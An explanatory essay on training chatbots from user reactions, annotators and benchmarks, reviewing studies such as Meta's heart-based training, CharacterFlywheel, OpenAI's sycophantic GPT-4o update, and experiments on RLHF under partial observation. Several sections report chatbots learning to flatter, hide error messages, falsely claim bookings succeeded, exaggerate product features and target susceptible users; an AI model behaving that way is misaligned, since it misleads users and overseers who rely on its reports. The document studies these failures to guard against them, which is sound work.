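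Users' reactions can't extend the designers' judgement in this way, because users have not read the guidelines. The reactions can be evidence of what satisfies people, which is mostly how Han and colleagues treat them. But they are a poor basis for deciding how a chatbot should behave, because someone who taps a heart is probably thanking the chatbot, not voting on how it should talk to everyone else, and the people who react are not representative of its users.

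### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues preferred this signal to thumbs up partly because it better predicted who would come back. A new user whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who already like a chatbot may both tap hearts and return, so this does not show that earning more hearts would bring anyone back.

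Because only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, the team built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had one. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, based on the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

Unlike annotators' comparisons, these examples never include two replies to the same message. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair at random and trained a reward model on the remaining replies, each labelled good or bad. Its accuracy at picking the reply that annotators preferred was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the pairs.

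The reward model predicted very well how often users gave hearts. The team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tested those versions on real users.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Two other reward models, both trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for all three chatbots. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

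| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so the true gain could be close to zero. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user sends many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

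Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 imply that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. These losses are modest, but they affect ordinary replies, while the extra hearts came from fewer than one message in 3,000.

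The chatbot's most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. It also learned to end conversations. People often left a heart as they signed off, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and repeated it each time the user typed more. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version should reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

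The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering these examples from the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to handle the problem.

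The 4% and 16% falls in helpfulness are weak evidence that users were served worse, because the helpfulness score predicts annotators' judgements, and the argument for using hearts was that these differ from users' judgements. The repeated goodbyes, however, are a fault that anyone would recognise without a guideline. The live results also count hearts, which were part of the reward, so they do not show whether users were more satisfied in any other way.

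### Annotators for the reward, users for the test

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind these characters, seven before its public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The team aimed for engagement throughout, measuring its breadth by how regularly people used the characters and its depth by how much active users used them.

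Nie and colleagues took their chatbot's main reward from trained annotators, although they aimed to change users' behaviour and so had as strong a reason as any developer to train on it directly. For each generation, annotators read a character's description and a conversation, often one from real use, and ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. The researchers trained reward models on the rankings, used these to train the chatbot, and compared the new version with the old one on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

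The team had also trained models to predict whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or write a comment. It found four biases that made these models unfit to use directly as the reward.

- Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. A model trained on this would favour long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite incentive and asked too many.)
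- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
- Reactions also reflected how pleased the user already was from earlier turns.

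The chatbot learns bad habits from the first two biases. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a GPT-4o update that flattered users (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*).

The last two biases instead give the chatbot little to learn from. The topic and the user's mood are the same whichever reply the chatbot gives, so a score that depends on them cannot show which reply is better. A comparison avoids this problem because the annotator sees two replies to the same conversation, and anything they share cancels out. Nie and colleagues eventually used only two of the behavioural models, those for continuing the conversation and for a thumbs up, to help select example replies for the chatbot to imitate.

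Annotators' judgements did not protect the team from reward hacking. Before releasing a version, the team calculated how often its reward models preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. Successful versions won 50 to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from public users, but only 43.7% on those from internal testing. In the live test, breadth of engagement was flat, at +0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. The version also used far more emojis than most others. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, much as OpenAI had found with its summaries. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

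Annotators' judgements of what is engaging were also noisy, and they went out of date. When three annotators judged each pair, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on the pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy stayed at 59% when tested against the answer of one annotator picked at random. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 did no better than chance on comparisons that annotators made in live chats two months later.

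Benchmarks showed a cost that neither annotators nor users would have been likely to notice. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it started from on all eight benchmarks for which the team published a comparison. Some of the falls were large:

| Benchmark | Llama 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 |
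| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 |

Version 7 came before the public launch, so public users' reactions can't have caused these losses. The losses may not matter much in a product for chatting with invented characters, but they would matter a great deal in a general assistant trained the same way.

### Feedback that users give without being asked

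Users rarely click hearts or thumbs, so researchers have looked for signals in things nearly every user does. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" implies that the first chart was inadequate. They labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was uncommon.

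Praise was also a questionable signal, because in both collections the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many of these requests were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage more such replies. A system that reinforced every praised reply would learn from these exchanges too.

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models on replies labelled good or bad, using the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues. The results ranged from a clear gain to a loss, depending on the model, the dataset and the benchmark. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each criticised reply to address the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewritten replies. For comparison, they also trained the small models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests.

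The rewritten replies gave better results than the fresh answers in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on the longer and more detailed tasks of WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model less faithful to requests that were already clear. Their labelling may also have contributed, because GPT-4o-mini, which found the feedback in the larger training sets, had correctly sorted only 55% of the hand-labelled messages into positive, negative or neither. Current models would probably label the logs much more accurately, but praise for breaking safety rules would still be a poor training signal.

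In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read chatbot replies. Their final data came from 59 paid workers, who asked chatbots about topics of their choice while a website logged their mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 of the tasks, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred.

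Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the reply they liked and to read further into it. Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, especially for long replies, because people had to move the mouse to scroll.

The team then trained eight small models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini mark the results out of ten. Predictions from text alone improved the average mark by 0.12, and predictions that included mouse movements improved it by 0.35. Training directly on workers' stated preferences improved it by only 0.11. Mouse movements may therefore be a better guide than stated preferences, but the predictions also came with a level of confidence that the training could use, which the workers' answers lacked,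 and this could explain some of the difference.

This experiment recorded annotators at work, so it shows that behaviour can add information to annotation. Ordinary users, who see one reply on the screen and have no question to answer, may read differently. The reward model also needs a record of someone reading each reply, so it cannot score the thousands of new outputs that reinforcement learning generates. Chang and colleagues also warn that companies might copy the method without users' consent.

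### Showing an AI agent what to do, or telling it

Users can also say what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared learning from such statements with learning from choices. In the experiment, 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Subjects' bonuses could depend on their own choices or on the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write good instructions. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a subject's choices, and another received the instructions. Each then predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs.

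The agent given the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given the written instructions. An agent given no information about the subject scored 65%, so neither source added much. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions.

Subjects varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. Subjects were poor judges of which would work better for them. When the agents differed in accuracy and subjects had to pick one, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably different from chance.

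When Claude wrote a description of each subject's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent that used the description scored 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' own averaged 239. The subjects apparently had preferences that could be put into words, but did not manage to write them down themselves.

Two features of the experiment favoured learning from choices. Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the agent predicted further choices of the same kind, so copying a habit counted as success even if the subject would rather not have that habit. The subjects also saw each lottery's exact prizes and probabilities, so they knew far more about what they were choosing than most users do. Instructions can also cover situations that have never come up. A traveller who has never had a layover of more than six hours can still tell an agent never to book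 one.

People's general statements about their priorities are less useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone liked improved them by 1.11 points.

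### What benchmarks measure well

A benchmark works best when there is an answer to check. A program passes or fails its tests, and a user's mood doesn't affect the result. Developers can put the same questions to every version, so they can see a fall from 68.0 to 50.5 in mathematics even if no user has complained. They can also include dangerous or rare requests instead of waiting for users to make them.

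A benchmark score applies only to the system that was tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven AI systems when used through an API, as developers' software does, and through a chat window. The questions and scoring were identical, but the accuracy and consistency of the answers differed. Developers therefore need to test the finished product as well as the model inside it.

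Values are harder to test because questions about them rarely have an agreed correct answer. *Position* (2026), a critique of tests of moral reasoning in AI, says researchers commonly work around this by giving people and models the same questionnaire and comparing their answers. In one study it cites, models answered consistently within each of two such questionnaires, but their support for abstract values conflicted with their judgements of concrete cases. A model could therefore look well aligned on one questionnaire and badly aligned on the other, and the scores would not show which result to believe.

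Consistency is easier to test than correctness. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes between them. One of its tests checks whether a model's moral verdict stays the same when the options appear in reverse order. This needs no answer key, but a model with terrible judgement could pass. Another test checks whether the model can identify the moral of each of 709 fables. It has an answer key because somebody has already decided what each fable teaches, whereas real dilemmas don't come with one.

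Even an answer key for one person would have errors, because people change their answers, as they did in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. A key made from someone's first answers would not match all of their later ones. The makers of a key for a whole population would also have to decide whose answers to use.

A match between decisions may not be enough. An adviser and a client can both favour turning down a job, the client to stay near an ill parent and the adviser because the salary is low. An answer key that lists only decisions would mark the adviser correct. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes decision alignment, where the decisions match, from reasoning alignment, where the reasons match. It found that reasoning alignment was particularly important to people seeking advice, and that neither kind guaranteed that they would let the AI act for them.

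Some tests of values don't need an answer key. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, for example, involves judging whether the answers to two requests are equally good, without deciding which political side is right. This works for measuring this kind of fairness, but not for deciding how frank a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving.

Preferences between whole answers reflect more than people's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the reasons users gave for preferring one reply to another. Users mentioned a fit with their values in only 11.4% of their explanations. Even when two replies expressed quite different values, people often chose based on helpfulness, accuracy or style. A developer who wants to learn about users' values therefore has to ask about them directly or compare replies that differ in little else.

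### The case for annotators

A developer can tell annotators what to judge and what to ignore. For example, *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) instructs experts to choose the option that is better crafted, more coherent or more appropriate, and to disregard how popular or controversial it is. No one can give such instructions to people scrolling through a feed. Nie and colleagues also filtered their comparisons, dropping pairs in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to judge replies by length or number of emojis.

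Developers pay annotators to be attentive and can check that they are. If several people judge the same pair of replies, a statistical method can jointly estimate the right answer and each person's reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the estimate makes allowance for people who got harder pairs. A developer can't make a comparable estimate from a heart reaction, because usually only one person sees that reply in that conversation.

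The case for annotators is strongest for safety. A user who wants help with a fraud will be pleased to get it, and the victims cannot rate the reply. Both the hearts and the praise in the chat logs favoured replies to requests that the model should have refused. Annotators can judge such replies without sharing the user's aim, and Meta trained its safety reward on experts' judgements of this kind.

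Many developers now replace some annotators with AI models, which are cheaper and can follow the same guidelines. But the models' preferences differ from users'. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. AI models asked to write more popular answers added evidence, explanations and explicit steps. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and slightly less explicit reasoning. The paper does not treat votes as a direct measure of preference, because they also depend on how many people see an answer. An AI judge may be right to favour careful reasoning, but developers should not assume that its judgements match users' preferences.

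### Choosing a source for each purpose

Automatic checks are the best reward for tasks with a right answer, because human judgement would add cost and error. People are still needed to judge whether a correct answer suits the person receiving it, for example whether a correct program is readable enough to maintain.

Users' behaviour is most useful for decisions that depend on the user's own situation and have quick, visible results. Cursor, for example, used it to interrupt programmers less often. Users' reactions can also help with tone, if a separate measure shows when cheerfulness has begun to replace substance. They are a poor reward for factual accuracy or for declining dangerous requests, where developers do better with annotators who have the relevant expertise and time to check.

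Users also contribute requests that annotators and benchmark makers cannot easily invent. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The reward still came mainly from annotators. Depth of engagement was 10.6% higher with the first model. A developer can therefore learn from what users ask without treating their reactions as the goal.

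Developers should test a model against a different source from the one that supplied its reward. Han and colleagues trained on predicted hearts and then counted hearts, so their test could not show that the goodbyes were a fault. Nie and colleagues trained mainly on annotators' judgements and tested the result on users, which revealed the fault in version 12. Their test measured whether people talked to Meta's characters more. Meta would have needed another measure, such as asking users a month later, to find out whether the conversations did them any good.

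## Choices made with incomplete information

A programmer who inserts a suggested line usually wants working code and believes that the line will work. The acceptance depends on both, and the two cannot be told apart in the log. Inserting a line with a hidden bug does not show that the programmer wanted the bug, just as eating a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it was avocado cream, did not show that Sam likes wasabi. The acceptance is evidence that inserting the line looked better than typing, given what the programmer could see.

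If most people misjudge the same kind of line in the same way, more data will not correct the mistake. Training then makes the problem worse, because the algorithm optimizes for whatever people accept, including what they accept by mistake.

### Familiar code and correct code

Suppose a coding assistant can solve a problem in two ways. Code A looks familiar, so users accept it 95% of the time, but it is correct only 60% of the time. Code B looks odd, and users accept it 70% of the time, although it is correct 90% of the time. The developer uses the threshold reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a refusal, so the average reward is the acceptance rate minus 0.25.

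Suppose also that correct code is worth 1 to the user, a bug costs 3, and refusing leaves the user at 0. If users are as likely to accept a faulty version as a correct one, the average benefits are

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.95 \times (0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3) = -0.57$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.70 \times (0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3) = +0.42$$

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept it | 95% | 70% |
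| It is correct | 60% | 90% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Average benefit to the user | −0.57 | +0.42 |

Training would make the assistant suggest A, although users would be better off with no suggestion at all.

Code B is still the better choice when we allow for real users catching some bugs. Even if every refusal of A caught a bug, A's average benefit would be −0.45, while B's would be +0.30 even if users refused only correct versions of it. B also leaves users with more correct code, with 63 correct solutions accepted in every 100 against 57 for A, so it would be better even if bugs did no harm.

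If a correct line gains the user 1 and an incorrect line loses 3, a line is worth inserting only if it has more than a 75% chance of being correct. Users who knew how often each kind of code worked would refuse A and accept B. The users here accept A because they overestimate how often it is correct, not because anything is wrong with what they want.

The figures are invented, and familiar code may often be better. The harm from this kind of error depends on how well people judge what they accept.

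### Accepting without checking

Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied 55 students in a first-year programming course. The students had an hour to solve a problem in Java, using a coding assistant called Clover that suggested one line at a time. Clover occasionally suggested a line that did not fit what the student was doing, such as one that lowered a counter that should go up. These lines were attention checks that the students did not know about, and a student who accepted one failed the check.

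Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions failed far more of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Part of this is automatic, because a student fails a check by accepting a planted suggestion. But the correlation would have been much weaker if the frequent accepters had taken the good suggestions and refused the planted ones. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect inattentive users rather than good suggestions.

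The students' finished programs are much less worrying. The correlation between accepting suggestions and passing the final tests was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero with 55 people. Students could repair a planted line later, and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the program to see whether they worked. For those students, accepting a line meant only that it was worth trying. The students were also beginners, and experienced programmers may well check more carefully.

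### The GPT-4o update

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice or reassurance can't test the answer by running it, as a programmer can with code, so the first impression counts for more. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

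OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the flattery worse.

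Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

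The trial with users could not settle the matter because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If people approve of flattery, a model that learned to flatter them will do well on such a trial. OpenAI found the problem after two days of monitoring wider use, partly through feedback from users, whose reactions had also helped to cause it. OpenAI then committed to testing for sycophancy before future releases, and to blocking a release on its testers' judgement even when the trials with users look good.

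### Approval before and after acting

An answer can please someone at the time and look much worse once they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They used Claude to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a message to a former partner that the user sends unchanged.

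Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs up.

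| Rated conversations | Share with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| All | 79.8% |
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

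The table's rows describe different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds after they acted. Sharma and colleagues also identified many of the cases in the last two rows by the user's expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings, so those two rows are weak evidence of how often people come to regret such advice.

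The case of users who adopted false beliefs is more worrying. Some seemed to have acted on those beliefs, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and as a group they still approved of the conversation. Acting on a false belief corrects someone's feedback only if they learn from the result that the belief was false.

All of these ratings come from users who chose to leave one, and those users may not be typical. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. They had also asked for the kind of answer they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and some might have asked even if they had understood the risk.

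Reward models seem to favour disempowering replies less than users do. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations that invited such a reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best one. The picks included about as many disempowering replies as a random selection would have, so using the reward model did not make such replies more common, but it did not do much to prevent them.

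### Learning to look good

A user who asks an AI agent to book a flight or install a program often sees only a short report of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a model when the people judging it see only part of what happened.

In their model, an evaluator sees a report *o* and forms a belief about the events behind it. *B*(*s*|*o*) is the probability the evaluator gives to events *s* after seeing *o*, and *G*(*s*) is how good those events really are for the evaluator. The report then looks as good as the average of *G* under the evaluator's belief:

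$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The evaluator compares reports by the logit rule, with *V* as the value of each report.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the actual events, so it treats *V* as if it were *G* and trains the policy to make its work look as good as possible.

Suppose that the best policy does not look best, and that another policy does. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy, the better-looking one must have at least one of two faults:

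- **Deceptive inflation:** evaluators overestimate its work by more, and this makes it look better.
- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate its work by less, but the work itself is worse.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same report. For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals how good the work looks minus how good it is. The better-looking policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

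Deceptive inflation can occur when an assistant that installs software is able to hide error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant tried and failed, then hid the error, or never tried to install the program. If users are not suspicious enough, they judge the assistant more favourably when it hides an error than when it shows one, so training teaches it to hide errors.

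A more suspicious user can cause the opposite fault. If a successful installation normally produces no message, a user who distrusts silence will favour an assistant that prints a long log, even though they would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

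Suppose users think that code of kind A is correct 90% of the time and code of kind B 80% of the time. With a rationality parameter of 5, the logit rule gives acceptance rates of 95% for A and 73% for B, close to those in the example.

| If the user inserts the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| How good it looks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| How good it is | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average overestimate | 1.44 | 0.32 |
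| Average underestimate | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The large overestimate for A comes from its bugs. Each buggy version looks worth 0.6 but is worth −3, an error of 3.6, and 40% of versions are buggy. By the formal definitions, A has both faults compared with B. "Deceptive" here means that false beliefs raise the reward, whether or not the assistant intends them.

Evaluators could avoid these errors if they knew exactly how the policy tends to behave. They could judge it correctly without seeing any particular case, just as users who knew that A fails 40% of the time would refuse it. A developer could therefore display the past accuracy of each kind of suggestion. But someone would have to measure that accuracy first, and the developer could then also put it directly into the reward.

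### When a few users are easier to please

Some people are easier to mislead than others, and a model can learn to recognise them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which language models simulated users and gave a chatbot thumbs up or down. The team trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds, using Ethayarajh and colleagues' method for learning from outputs labelled good or bad. The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky behaviour and opinions on politics.

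When simulated users rewarded bad answers, a chatbot learned to give such answers within a few rounds. It said bookings had succeeded when they had failed, because users could not see the failed attempt and disliked hearing about errors. It also encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

The team then made only 2% of the users seeking emotional support susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful encouragement, but still answered everyone else properly.

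A calculation shows why the other 98% offer so little protection. Suppose they give a frank answer a thumbs up 80% of the time and a flattering one 30%. The susceptible 2% give the frank answer a thumbs up 30% of the time and the flattering one 90%.

| Policy | Average rate of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 31.2% |
| Be frank with everyone | 79.0% |
| Flatter only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

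If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, the majority's choices would keep it frank. But it can tell users apart, so it gets the most reward by flattering the few who reward flattery. The gain is only 1.2 percentage points, but training reinforces even small gains, and a developer looking at the average would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved some test scores but did little to prevent the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings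 and began to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment used simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues think the simulated ratings are plausible only for some minority of users. Anthropic found signs of moderate or severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval, in about 2% of the December 2025 conversations. That happens to match the share in the experiment, but a vulnerable person will not necessarily reward bad advice.

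Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. This is a good reason to prefer annotators to users when the reward is for personal advice.

### Waiting to see what people keep

A simple remedy is to count people's reactions later, when they know more. Even a few seconds can make a difference. The students using Clover pressed Tab to accept about 35 suggestions each, on average. They edited 17.7 of these straight away, deleted 0.6 and left 17.1 unchanged. Counting key presses would therefore have given about twice as many acceptances as counting unchanged lines. But an edited line may still have given the student a useful start.

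Longer delays give users time to find bugs. Suppose they find and undo half of the bugs in accepted code within a week, and the developer rewards only code that is still there. Users accept 95 of every 100 suggestions of code A, including 38 with bugs, and later undo 19, which leaves 76. They accept 70 of every 100 suggestions of code B, including 7 with bugs, and undo 3.5, which leaves 66.5. Code A still receives more reward. Users would have to find and undo about 81% of the bugs before code B received more.

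The developer could also penalise code that users undo more heavily than code they refuse. If users find half the bugs, a penalty of 1 for each undone suggestion gives B an average reward of 0.39 and A 0.37. But the size of this penalty cannot be learned from the acceptances, so the developer has to decide how much worse a bug is than an unwanted suggestion.

Delay also makes training harder. Cursor updates its coding agent about every five hours, and its training algorithm needs reactions to the current version. A reaction that arrived after a week would be to a version that Cursor had since replaced more than thirty times. It would also be harder to interpret, since a programmer may delete good code because the project has changed.

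The developer would miss some faults however long it waited. A security flaw can stay in a file for years because nobody notices it, and the developer would count the flawed code as work the user kept. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets following advice Claude gave in a conversation may not return to say so.

### Ratings after simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three products, and only the chatbot can see their full details.

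1. The customer asks about the products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The customer rates the chatbot in the light of the result.

For comparison, the team trained another version on ratings given before the customer learned the result. Language models played the customers in both cases. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the RLHS version said truthfully that none did. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied but benefited less.

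Two hundred people then played the customer, each using one of the two chatbots. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
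| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The measure of benefit is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest score is 1.

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Customers who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to benefit more. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other chatbot, whose training had raised its ratings partly by making them less informative about how much customers benefited.

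Simulated results help because nothing the chatbot says can change them. The simulator can work out whether the television has 8K resolution without reading the conversation, so a false promise may win a sale but will not improve the result. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot cannot benefit from inflating the customer's hopes. An inaccurate simulator would still reward some bad advice, but its errors would not come from the chatbot's claims.

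The method's main drawback is that the developer needs a good simulator. In the shop, a table of product features determined whether each purchase was suitable. No such table exists for a pension plan or for a design decision in a large program, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. The participants also shopped for features the experimenters had assigned them, so the study does not test how well people can rate a simulation of their own future.

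### Modelling beliefs separately

A developer could instead keep using immediate acceptances and correct for what people believed when they made them. Take the users who thought that code A was correct 90% of the time and code B 80% of the time. If the developer knows these beliefs and the rationality parameter, the acceptance rates reveal that inserted code looked worth 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. Let *x* be the value of correct code to the users and *c* the cost of a bug. Then

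$$0.9x - 0.1c = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8x - 0.2c = 0.2$$

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *c* = 3. The developer now knows how much users mind bugs. The developer can also run tests, find that A is correct only 60% of the time, and conclude that users would not want it.

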